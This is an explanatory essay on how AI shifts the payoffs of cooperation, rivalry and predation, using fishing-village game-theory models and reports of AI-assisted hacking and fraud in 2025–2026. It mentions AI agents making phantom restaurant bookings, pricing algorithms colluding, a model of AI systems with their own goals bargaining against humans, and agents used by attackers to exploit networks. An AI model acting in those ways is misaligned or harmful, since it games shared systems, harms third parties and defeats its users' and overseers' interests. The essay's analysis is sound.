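# How AI Changes the Payoffs of Cooperation, Rivalry and Predation

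## Cooperation, rivalry and predation as strategies

People, firms and states can gain by working with others, by outdoing them, or by taking from them. Which works best depends on things like how much a party can gain by breaking a deal, whether anyone will notice, and whether the two sides will need each other again. Economists and game theorists have studied these choices since the mid-twentieth century. Advanced AI can change the conditions that favour each one, and AI agents now do some of the buying, bargaining and competing themselves. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal.

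Suppose two firms fish the same bay. If both hold back, the stock renews itself and each earns 3 million dollars a year. If one sends out extra boats while the other holds back, the first lands most of the fish and earns 5 million, and the other earns nothing. If both send extra boats, the stock shrinks and each earns 1 million. A firm could instead leave the bay alone and raid the other's cold store, taking fish worth 2 million at a cost of half a million.

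Holding back is cooperation, which means acting so that the parties jointly gain, though each gives something up or takes a risk. Each firm gives up fish it could have landed and risks earning nothing. Sending extra boats is rivalry, which means trying to outdo others for a prize that not all can have, within rules that leave them free to compete. The raid is predation, which means gaining by taking, without consent, what others hold or produce.

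| Strategy | Effect on the other party | Effect on the total | In the bay (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Gains | Rises | Both hold back: 3 and 3 |
| Rivalry | Usually loses | Can rise or fall | One sends extra boats: 5 and 0 |
| Predation | Loses | Falls by the cost of the struggle | One raids the other's store: 4.5 and 1 |

Rivalry lowers the total in this bay because the fish are limited, but a firm that outdid its neighbour by using an engine that burned half the fuel would raise the total. A raid cannot raise it because a raid catches no fish. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compares rivalry to running faster in a race and predation to tripping the other runner. He argues that production and exchange increase a society's wealth, while predation only redistributes it and uses some of it up in the struggle.

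Biologists sort social acts in a similar way. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) uses four categories: mutualism helps both actor and recipient, altruism helps only the recipient, selfishness helps only the actor, and spite helps neither. Extra boats and night raids both count as selfishness, so the two parties' payoffs are not enough to separate rivalry from predation. The distinction also depends on who was entitled to what. Nobody owns a fish before it is caught, so the firm with extra boats takes only an opportunity from its neighbour. If the government then gives each firm a quota, the same boats landing the same fish may be taking the neighbour's share, so a change in the law can turn rivalry into predation.

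### Buyers, cartels and lawsuits

Most real cases have more than two parties. Suppose fish costs 3 dollars a kilo to land and sells for 5, and one firm cuts its price to 4 to win customers. The other firm is worse off because it must match the price or lose trade. But the dollar that the sellers lose on each kilo goes to the buyers, and the total gain across sellers and buyers rises because people who would pay 4.50 but not 5 now get fish that they value at more than it cost to land.

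If the firms now agree to keep the price at 5, they are cooperating by the definition above, because both gain and each risks the other quietly undercutting it. The buyers pay for this gain. In economics, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no say in the choice is an externality, and cooperation within a group that takes from people outside it is collusion. An agreement to protect the stock can look much the same from outside, because there too the two firms agree to land less fish. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of the stock, because a limit that lets it recover brings buyers more fish in later years, while one that only keeps fish scarce brings them a higher price.

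Lawsuits are even harder to classify. Hirshleifer counts them, with strikes and family squabbles, among the usually nonviolent forms of conflict. A firm that sues to recover fish taken in a raid is defending what it produced, but one that files a baseless claim, expecting its neighbour to pay 200,000 dollars to avoid a trial costing 300,000, is preying on that neighbour. Both suits use lawyers' time without producing any fish, which is one reason economists group taking and guarding together as appropriation.

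An act can therefore be cooperative without being good. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme for AI that helps people and machines cooperate, and part of the paper covers how this could do harm. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another. Students share answers in exams, and bidders at auctions agree on what to offer. A more united country can be more dangerous to its neighbours. Some of the skills used to cooperate can also be used to exploit or coerce. Understanding what someone wants helps in finding both a deal and a weak spot, and the ability to commit to an action makes threats believable as well as promises. Coercion cannot simply be removed from cooperation either, because a contract works partly because each side has agreed to be punished if it breaks its word.

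Rivalry, by contrast, can do more good than its reputation suggests. Competition rewards effort, brings out private information and moves resources to better uses, and Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that competition between groups drove the major steps in the evolution of cooperation. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a more surprising benefit in a simulation of 10,000 players on a grid. Each player met four neighbours every round and tended to copy richer ones. Cooperators produced wealth and defectors lived off them. Fighters staked part of their resources in contests that the larger stake was more likely to win, which moved wealth between players but created none. For some stake sizes, the fighters held the defectors in check, so cooperators survived at levels of temptation to defect that would otherwise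 have wiped them out. The model includes no laws or buyers, so it shows little more than that this effect is possible.

Some writers use "cooperation" more broadly. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition between individuals. This definition has merits, but it makes it hard to ask whether a given act of cooperation was good.

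Dafoe and colleagues conjecture that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on balance. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They add that larger cooperative units, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. The argument that coercive gains cancel out looks incomplete. Two firms that both hire raiders and guards may end up where they started, but they still have to pay the wages. And if only one firm gets better at raiding, no matching gain offsets its advantage.

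### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Both firms earn more if they both hold back than if they both race, but they may still race. The table gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second, in millions.

| | B holds back | B sends extra boats |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sends extra boats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 5 by sending extra boats and only 3 by holding back. If B sends extra boats, A earns 1 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. So A should send extra boats whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. If both do, they earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

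Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both do better if both kept silent. In the general form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes, each player can get the temptation T for cheating a cooperator, the reward R for joint cooperation, the punishment P when both cheat, or the sucker's payoff S for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. Both sending boats is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it need not be good for anyone. A situation like this, in which each party's best choice leads to a result worse for all, is a social dilemma.

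The table would look the same if the second option were raiding instead of extra boats, provided the payoffs kept their order. Ordinary trade has this structure too. If Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, each does best by keeping one cap and receiving the other, so without trust or enforcement neither hands one over. A lone defector can also leave the cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls foul dealing. His example is a lawless world in which everyone disarms except one person. A lone defector always has this effect in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, because S is below P, so a firm may send out its extra boats as much from fear as from greed.

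Cooperation is easier in other situations. Suppose the bay also holds a shoal that can only be caught by two boats working one large net, while either boat can get a safe 3 by fishing alone with lines.

| | B joins the net | B fishes alone |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the net | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A fishes alone | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is the stag hunt, from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can take a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria. If A is sure that B will join, A does best by joining too. If A thinks B is equally likely to join or fish alone, joining is worth 2 on average and fishing alone is worth 3, so A fishes alone. Joining is worthwhile only if A is at least 75% confident that B will join.

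In a stag hunt, talking can help the players cooperate. If one skipper says "I will bring the net" and the other believes it, the first has every reason to bring it, as Dafoe and colleagues point out for the original version of the game. Such a promise doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the firm that makes it gains by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for everyone fails because a party will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to.

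### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Firms in the same bay meet again next season, which affects their calculations. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on next season's earnings relative to this season's. A firm may give next season less weight because it is impatient or because there may not be a next season, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) calls this weight the shadow of the future.

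Suppose B follows a harsh rule that game theorists call Grim: hold back until the other firm cheats, then send extra boats forever. If A holds back too, it earns R every season, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If A cheats, it earns T once and P in every season after that, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

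δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold weight on the future is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At that weight, holding back and cheating are both worth 6 million. Above it, cooperation can be an equilibrium even between firms that care nothing for each other. Because Grim is the strongest punishment available in this game, the formula gives a minimum, and milder punishments may need a heavier weight on the future. The end of the relationship must also stay uncertain. If both firms know which season is the last, they will cheat in it, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

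Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because cheating every season is also an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people who played for money. In their first repeated game, 51% of players cooperated in the opening round when the condition held and 34% when it did not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 53% and 17%. Players seem to have learned mainly to give up on cooperation where it could not last.

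Part of the reason is that the formula leaves out S, the loss from being the only cooperator. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to play Grim or to cheat every season. Then A needs a weight of at least (T − R + P − S) / (T − S), which is 0.6 in the bay. In games that met this stricter condition, Dal Bó and Fréchette found 63% cooperating by the fifteenth game, against 20% in the rest. A long relationship turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where each player may still doubt that the other will cooperate.

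### What AI agents could change

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mostly reserves the word "agent" for systems that are fairly autonomous and goal-directed. In early 2025, it described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders. Agents have since spread into ordinary work, both alone and in teams. An agent that serves its principal faithfully does not resolve a social dilemma. For example, two faithful agents working for two fishing firms inherit the firms' conflict and may pursue it faster.

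AI agents can change the quantities in the formulas, starting with the temptation, T. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. People could always have done this by telephone, but few would spend an evening making the calls. When the effort disappears, T rises. If T in the bay example rose from 5 to 9, the weight needed on the future would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. In a thought experiment by Trivedi and colleagues about where this might lead, three rival booking systems make phantom reservations, restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. Restaurants could prevent this by charging deposits, which would bring T back down.

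The chance of detection matters as much. The derivation assumed that B always notices cheating. If B notices each act only with probability q, and doesn't respond to the acts it misses, the same algebra gives a threshold of (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)). In the bay, the threshold is 0.5 when q is 1, about 0.67 when q is 0.5, and 0.8 when q is 0.25. AI can raise q by comparing landing records with satellite pictures, or lower it by forging convincing records.

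Cooperation also depends on how likely the parties are to meet again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that this is why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities and tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. Software is easy to copy, and an agent that can reappear under a new name is a stranger in every encounter. If a record of past conduct follows the agent or its principal, the prospect of future encounters again gives it more reason to cooperate.

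Finally, transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement, can prevent a deal that would otherwise hold. At a weight of 0.5, holding back for good instead of racing is worth (R − P) / (1 − δ) = 4 million dollars to each firm. If surveys, lawyers and inspectors cost each firm more than that, the firms will race, even though neither would have broken the deal. Agents that negotiate and check compliance cheaply would make many smaller deals worthwhile. Some of those deals would be cartels, and Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law warning that pricing algorithms may come to collude without explicit communication.

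## What shifts effort from producing to taking

A fishing firm that can also raid its neighbour has to decide how much effort to put into fishing and how much into raiding. Two founders of modern economics described this kind of choice, but economists were slow to study it. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interested people can act with the consent of those they affect, which he called contract, or without it, which he called war. Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people either produce goods or turn to the "appropriation of goods produced by others". Trygve Haavelmo built the first mathematical model of the choice in 1954, but economists almost completely ignored it, as Skaperdas notes in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* (2003). Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict* (2006), credit Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman with leading a revival that began around 1990.

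These economists treat taking as a kind of work, like producing or guarding. A rational party assigns people to taking until one more person would add as much by producing or guarding as by taking.

### Two villages without a court

Suppose two villages each have R workers, and no police or court stands over them. Village 1 makes g₁ of its workers guards, who protect its own catch and raid its neighbour's, and sends the rest to fish. Village 2 does the same with g₂. Each fisher lands A tonnes, so the total catch is A(2R − g₁ − g₂). None of it is safe, and the villages end up dividing all of it according to their strength. Village 1's share is

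p₁ = g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ).

A formula like this, which converts each side's effort into its share of a prize or its chance of winning it, is called a contest success function. The exponent m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead in effort raises a side's share. If village 1 has twice as many guards as village 2, its share is 59% when m is 0.5, 67% when m is 1 and 80% when m is 2. Luck matters less when m is higher. The formula can describe either a winner-take-all fight or a peaceful division under the threat of one, and a village that cares only about its average catch will treat the two alike.

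Village 1 wants to maximise p₁ × A(2R − g₁ − g₂). One more guard raises its share but takes a fisher off the water, and at the best choice the two effects balance:

A × [(∂p₁/∂g₁)(2R − g₁ − g₂) − p₁] = 0.

The villages are identical, so in equilibrium both choose the same number g and each gets half the catch. At that point ∂p₁/∂g₁ equals m/(4g), and the condition becomes

(m/4g) × 2(R − g) = 1/2, which simplifies to m(R − g) = g, or g = mR / (1 + m).

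A third of each village's workers are guards when m is 0.5, half when m is 1, and two thirds when m is 2.

With 12 workers in each village, one tonne per fisher and m at 1, each village posts six guards and takes home 6 tonnes. If neither posted guards, each could take home 12. But neither village gains by changing only its own number of guards. With five, village 1 would get 5/11 of 13 tonnes, and with seven it would get 7/13 of 11 tonnes, both about 5.9 tonnes. An agreement to disarm would not last, because the first village to post a single guard would take the entire catch of 23 tonnes.

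### Gains that cancel and gains that don't

The table starts from this case and changes one condition at a time.

| What changes | Guards in villages 1 and 2 | Total catch (tonnes) | Catch each takes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 and 6 | 12 | 6 and 6 |
| Every fisher lands twice as much | 6 and 6 | 24 | 12 and 12 |
| Every guard is twice as effective | 6 and 6 | 12 | 6 and 6 |
| Decisiveness falls to 0.5 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 8 and 8 |
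| Decisiveness rises to 2 | 8 and 8 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Village 1's guards are four times as effective | 4 and 8 | 12 | 8 and 4 |
| Village 1's fishers land four times as much | 5 and 10 | 30 | 10 and 20 |
| Half of each village's catch is secure | 3 and 3 | 18 | 9 and 9 |

Better fishing doesn't reduce the number of guards, because A multiplies both terms in the condition and cancels out. A better net raises the value of fishing and the value of stealing the neighbour's catch in the same proportion. Both villages get richer, but half their workers are still guards. Cheaper or better arms don't change the split either if both sides get them, since doubling every guard's effect multiplies the top and bottom of the share formula by the same amount. So if AI made fishing, guarding and raiding ten times as productive for everyone, the villages would divide their effort just as before.

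The cancellation fails if the property people fight over gains value and ordinary work does not. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) describes a model in which two groups fight over oil land, using labour that could otherwise make butter. When oil can be sold at a fixed world price, arming rises in proportion to that price. The paper cites a study of Colombia, where oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005 and paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. It also describes a model by Dal Bó and Dal Bó in which a boom in industries that use much capital and little labour can increase taking, because it lowers what people give up by leaving ordinary work. By the same reasoning, if AI raised the value of property while holding down wages, we would expect more predation even as the economy grew.

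Greater decisiveness (m) does more harm because each side gains more from a small lead, and both respond by arming. AI would raise m if a slightly better system won nearly every encounter, and lower it if luck came to matter more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a game in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Relative capability matters in this game, but the formula does not show how much of the prize a small lead would win. As of 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions, even for ordinary weapons, so there was little to check a claim that AI makes leads decisive against.

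Unequal access has a different effect. Suppose each of village 1's guards counts for a of village 2's, with m at 1. Write F for the number of fishers in both villages and S for total fighting strength, ag₁ + g₂. The two villages' conditions are then

g₂F = g₁S and ag₁F = g₂S.

Dividing one condition by the other gives g₂ = √a × g₁, so village 1's share is √a / (1 + √a). Putting this back into either condition gives F = g₁ + g₂, so half of all workers are guards whatever the value of a. A fourfold advantage therefore gets village 1 two thirds of the catch but leaves total waste unchanged. Village 1 can cut its guards to four, while village 2 needs eight to limit its losses. At a decisiveness of 2, the same advantage would get village 1 about 72% of a smaller catch.

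Courts as well as weapons can give one side such an advantage. Skaperdas and Vaidya use a similar parameter for a court's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the villages' model, if a court gave truthful arguments four times the weight of false ones, the honest side would get two thirds of what was in dispute, but the two sides together would spend as much on lawyers as if the court weighed both equally. In a contest for a fixed prize, the two sides would put in less effort when they were unevenly matched.

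Parties can also differ in how much they would lose if cooperation broke down. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and AI systems that have goals of their own. If the bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction of what they had before AI, while the AI systems may lose nothing. A side with less to lose from conflict can usually hold out for more, even if it never fights.

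### Who comes out ahead

Suppose each fisher in village 1 lands four times as much as one in village 2. Village 1 gives up more fish for every fisher it moves to guard duty, so it posts five guards while village 2 posts ten, and it gets a third of the combined catch. Village 1 still gains from its better boats, taking home 10 tonnes instead of 6, but village 2's haul rises from 6 tonnes to 20. Where property is secure, more productive people usually earn more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that insecurity can reverse this, and suggest that the reversal helps explain why kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who grew their food.

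Over time, the reversal can also discourage invention. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite work by Gonzalez showing that a party may turn down a better technology, even a free one, because using it would weaken its position in the struggle. They offer the water mill as a possible case, since the Romans had it by the first century but it did not spread widely until the eleventh. It is hard to know how much of that delay came from insecure property.

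A richer side can end up with no more income than a poorer one. Suppose one village has 16 workers and the other 8, with equal skill and m at 1. Each village's condition for choosing guards depends on the total catch but not on its own number of workers, so both still post six. The richer village sends ten people to fish and the poorer one sends two, yet each takes home 6 tonnes. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) named this effect. The poorer side improves its relative position by putting a larger share of its resources into fighting. Hirshleifer thought this could help explain why political systems often redistribute income from rich to poor.

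The paradox fails when the gap in resources is too wide. The two sides end up equal only if the poorer one has more than m / (m + 2) of the richer one's resources. That is a fifth when m is 0.5, a third when m is 1 and half when m is 2. Below that level, the poorer side runs out of people to arm. If a village of 4 workers faces one of 20 and m is 1, the poorer village makes everyone a guard and gets 41% of the catch, still far above its 17% of the workers. At a decisiveness of 4, it gets only about 12%. If AI made conflict more decisive, weaker parties could lose much of the protection they get from fighting harder. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that wealth matters more when people dislike risk or when the two sides' products are more valuable together than apart.

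### Security and norms

So far, a village has had to fight for every fish. Now suppose that each village keeps a fraction s of its own catch for certain, and that only the rest is open to raids. Village 1 then maximises

sA(R − g₁) + (1 − s)p₁A(2R − g₁ − g₂).

Taking the derivative and setting g₁ = g₂ = g gives

(1 − s) × [m(R − g)/(2g) − 1/2] = s, or g = mR(1 − s) / (1 + s + m(1 − s)).

When m is 1, this reduces to R(1 − s)/2, so securing half the catch cuts the share of workers who guard from 50% to 25%. When m is 2, the share falls from 67% to 40%. Security discourages taking because it leaves less to steal and because a worker moved from fishing to guarding gives up some catch that the village would certainly have kept.

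AI could raise s by making it cheaper to watch a store or trace stolen goods, or lower s by finding ways to break in. A firm's own AI can also increase what a thief could reach. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models cyberattacks as a contest of this kind, and in its model a firm's exposure to loss grows with the capability of the AI systems it uses.

The formula treats security as free, but states pay a lot for it. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that California budgeted 14.75 billion dollars for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65% of what it spent on higher education. World military spending was about 2.3% of output in 2023. They also cite an estimate that conflict costs an average of 8% of consumption, based on a large sample of countries over thirty years, and around half in many low-income countries. By comparison, standard estimates of the economic distortion from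 taxes range from 0.5% to 2.5% of output. The conflict figures measure several different things and do not test the model, but the large gap between rich and poor countries is roughly what we would expect if security varies widely.

Customs about how to settle disputes can also reduce arming. Skaperdas and Vaidya consider two parties who divide the insecure part of their income equally, regardless of who has more weapons. If both could count on this rule, neither would arm. But in their one-shot model, the parties would follow the rule only if fighting would destroy at least half of what is in dispute. If 10 tonnes are at stake and a fight would destroy 3, a village that respects the rule gets 5, while one that attacks an unarmed neighbour gets nearly 7.

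A rule that partly reflects strength is easier to sustain and still saves some guards. In the village model, suppose each village gets what it would expect from a fight, plus half of what the two save by not fighting. If a fight would destroy half the catch and m is 1, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula gives four guards per village instead of six.

The rules also affect what inventive people spend their time on. Baumol (1990) argued in *Entrepreneurship* that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people do. Their work may be productive, such as developing better goods or methods, unproductive, such as finding a new legal trick that diverts money to themselves, or destructive, such as organised crime. In ancient Rome, a man of rank could respectably make money from land, lending or political office, but not from industry or commerce, which former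 slaves largely ran. Cicero, whom historians consider an honest governor, made 2.2 million sesterces from a term in Cilicia, more than three times the annual income he thought enough for a life of luxury. Baumol drew his cases from historians' work and did not consider them proof, but they suggest that governments may find it easier to change what enterprise earns than to create more of it. His argument implies that AI's effect depends partly on whether its most inventive users can earn more by building or by taking.

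### Other contests, more parties and a longer future

Several of these results depend on the share formula. In the ratio form above, a single guard takes everything from a village that has none, so peace can never be an equilibrium. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw, because countries do sometimes live in peace, and sometimes one surrenders without losing everything. He proposed a formula based on the difference in effort:

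p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g₂ − g₁))),

where k plays the part of decisiveness. He thought this form suited conflicts in which the losers have somewhere to hide, information is poor or the victors grow tired. The ratio form is a better fit for an open battlefield where everyone can see what the other side has.

With the difference form, the villages' condition becomes (k/4) × 2(R − g) = 1/2, so g = R − 1/k, or zero if 1/k is larger than R. With 12 workers each and k at 0.05, neither village posts a guard. If everyone's guards become twice as effective, k doubles to 0.1 and each village posts two. Cheap weapons that reach both sides equally can therefore end a peace, although under the ratio form they change nothing. Equal access to AI tools that help attackers and defenders alike is thus not always harmless.

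One side can also give up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a fixed prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it less spends nothing on the contest and keeps about 7% of the prize.

In the ratio model, the share of workers who serve as guards rises with the number of parties. If n identical villages all contest one pool of fish, the same derivation gives g = m(n − 1)R / (1 + m(n − 1)). With m at 1, guards make up two thirds of the workers when there are three villages and nine tenths when there are ten. Skaperdas similarly argues that competition among warlords uses up more resources as their number grows, though a single ruler who replaces them may take even more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that parties who form groups usually waste less than parties who fight alone, even though the members then quarrel over how to divide what they win.

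The villages also make their choice only once. In the bay, valuing the future more made cooperation easier to sustain, but Skaperdas shows that it can make cooperation harder when one side can eliminate the other. Suppose two equally strong sides have a catch of 100 tonnes to divide this year and another 100 tonnes next year. They have already armed for this year, and each would have to give up 20 tonnes to stay armed next year. A fight now would destroy 20 tonnes of this year's catch, but the winner would get all of next year's and would not need arms.

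If they settle, each gets 50 now and 30 next year. If they fight, each can expect 40 now (half of 80) and 50 next year (half of 100). With a weight of δ on next year, fighting is better when 40 + 50δ is more than 50 + 30δ, or when δ is above 0.5.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out a related case in which the sides choose how much to arm and a war also reduces next year's resources. If both years count equally and m is 1, two equal sides prefer war when it would destroy less than 20% of what they are fighting over. If next year counts half as much, the figure falls to about 14%. Lower decisiveness also makes war less attractive, because the sides spend less on arms in peacetime and so have less to gain from removing each other. Both sides would do better still by disarming for good, but neither can credibly commit to staying disarmed.

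## Theft, fraud and hacking with AI

A thief who breaks into a company's computers weighs up much the same things as a village deciding whether to raid its neighbour. Suppose a successful break-in would bring the thief b dollars, each attempt costs c, and the victim's defences stop an attempt with probability p. An attempt earns b(1 − p) − c on average, so it stops paying once

p > 1 − c/b.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives this threshold in a model of attackers and defenders. If the stolen data is worth $10,000 and an attempt costs $2,000, defences must stop more than 80% of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost to $20, defences must stop more than 99.8%.

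The argument that AI raises the return to taking has four premises: attacks come to cost little per target, skill stops being scarce, small victims become worth attacking, and defence does not keep pace. The return to taking also has to rise more than the return to honest work, because equal gains in both cancelled out in the villages' model. Fraud is grouped with theft here because someone tricked into paying has not consented to what really happens to the money.

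### Cheaper attacks and new victims

The evidence that attacks have become cheaper is fairly strong. Many attackers now use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security teams originally used these programs to test defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote on 24 November 2026 that attackers were combining them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an agent only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Thieves still have to sell what they steal or collect a ransom, so the cost of a whole crime may have fallen by less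 than the cost of a break-in.

Skill may still be scarce. The NCSC said that the frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). They work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments*). So far, AI seems to have replaced more of the labour in an attack than the judgement. That could change soon. On 1 December, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the test as having no planted flaw.

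A tool can remain easy to get after it is withdrawn. Attackers were abusing one open-source framework, ARTEX, within weeks of its release in July 2026. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible online by late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

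Cheaper attacks also make smaller victims worth attacking. An attack pays when b is greater than c/(1 − p). If defences stop 90% of attempts, a victim has to be worth more than 20,000 dollars when an attempt costs 2,000, but only 200 dollars when it costs 20. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that attackers used to have more flaws available than they could exploit, so they chose victims who were likely to pay off. Many badly defended organisations may have been safe only because attackers were busy elsewhere. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* describes how AI removed another protection, the language barrier that had made Japanese companies hard targets for foreign hackers.

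Attackers who can reach small victims may still prefer large ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examines whether AI would let criminals who used to attack small organisations move up to richer, better-defended ones.

### Attacks and fraud in 2025 and 2026

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 2,094 reports of data breaches between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received fewer than 200 a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Of the October breaches, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each. Without the same breakdown for earlier years, we can't tell whether attackers have moved to smaller victims.

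The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks, because one break-in at a cloud provider may lead many of its customers to report a breach. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a private research firm counted 237 breaches in November, including 52 at providers of business services such as email distribution, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. An attack on one provider affected about 2,200 companies, so thieves can reach thousands of small firms at once.

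Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September. Some of these may have replaced attacks that people would have carried out by hand, so total attacks may have risen by less. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

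The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It named no victims and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements show that the problem is widespread, but they can't be used to measure its growth.

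For fraud, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published separate AI figures for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land reported that AI featured in 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints and in $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses, or about 4% of losses. Total losses rose by 26% that year. Even if AI caused all the AI-related losses, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

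The true share could be much larger, because victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. The FBI said its AI totals might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about 40,000 dollars, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This gap may reflect the types of scam involved rather than AI making scammers more persuasive, since investment scams, the costliest category overall, made up 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses.

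### Whether defence keeps pace

Writers on military strategy use the term offence-defence balance for how much attackers and defenders each have to invest to win. AI helps both find flaws in software, but a defender also has to fix them without breaking anything else. A hospital cannot shut down its records to test an update, whereas an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found with AI appears to have caused some of the outages in the United States in autumn 2026. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* explains that some older systems no longer receive updates, so their owners have to replace them or bring them back into support.

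The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

Defenders have made large gains too. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Defenders can also prove that some kinds of flaw are absent. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs that someone tries. A computer can check each step of the proof, but writing it can take years of work. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce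 this work. Each proof still covers only the property it states, so proving that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error will not stop an employee from giving a password to a caller.

Even without such proofs, the NCSC thinks established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks also generate so much suspicious activity that they are easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. This is evidence against the claim that defence cannot keep pace. But many organisations neglected good practice for years, and they have less time to catch up now that attacks take little effort.

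### The adversarial discount

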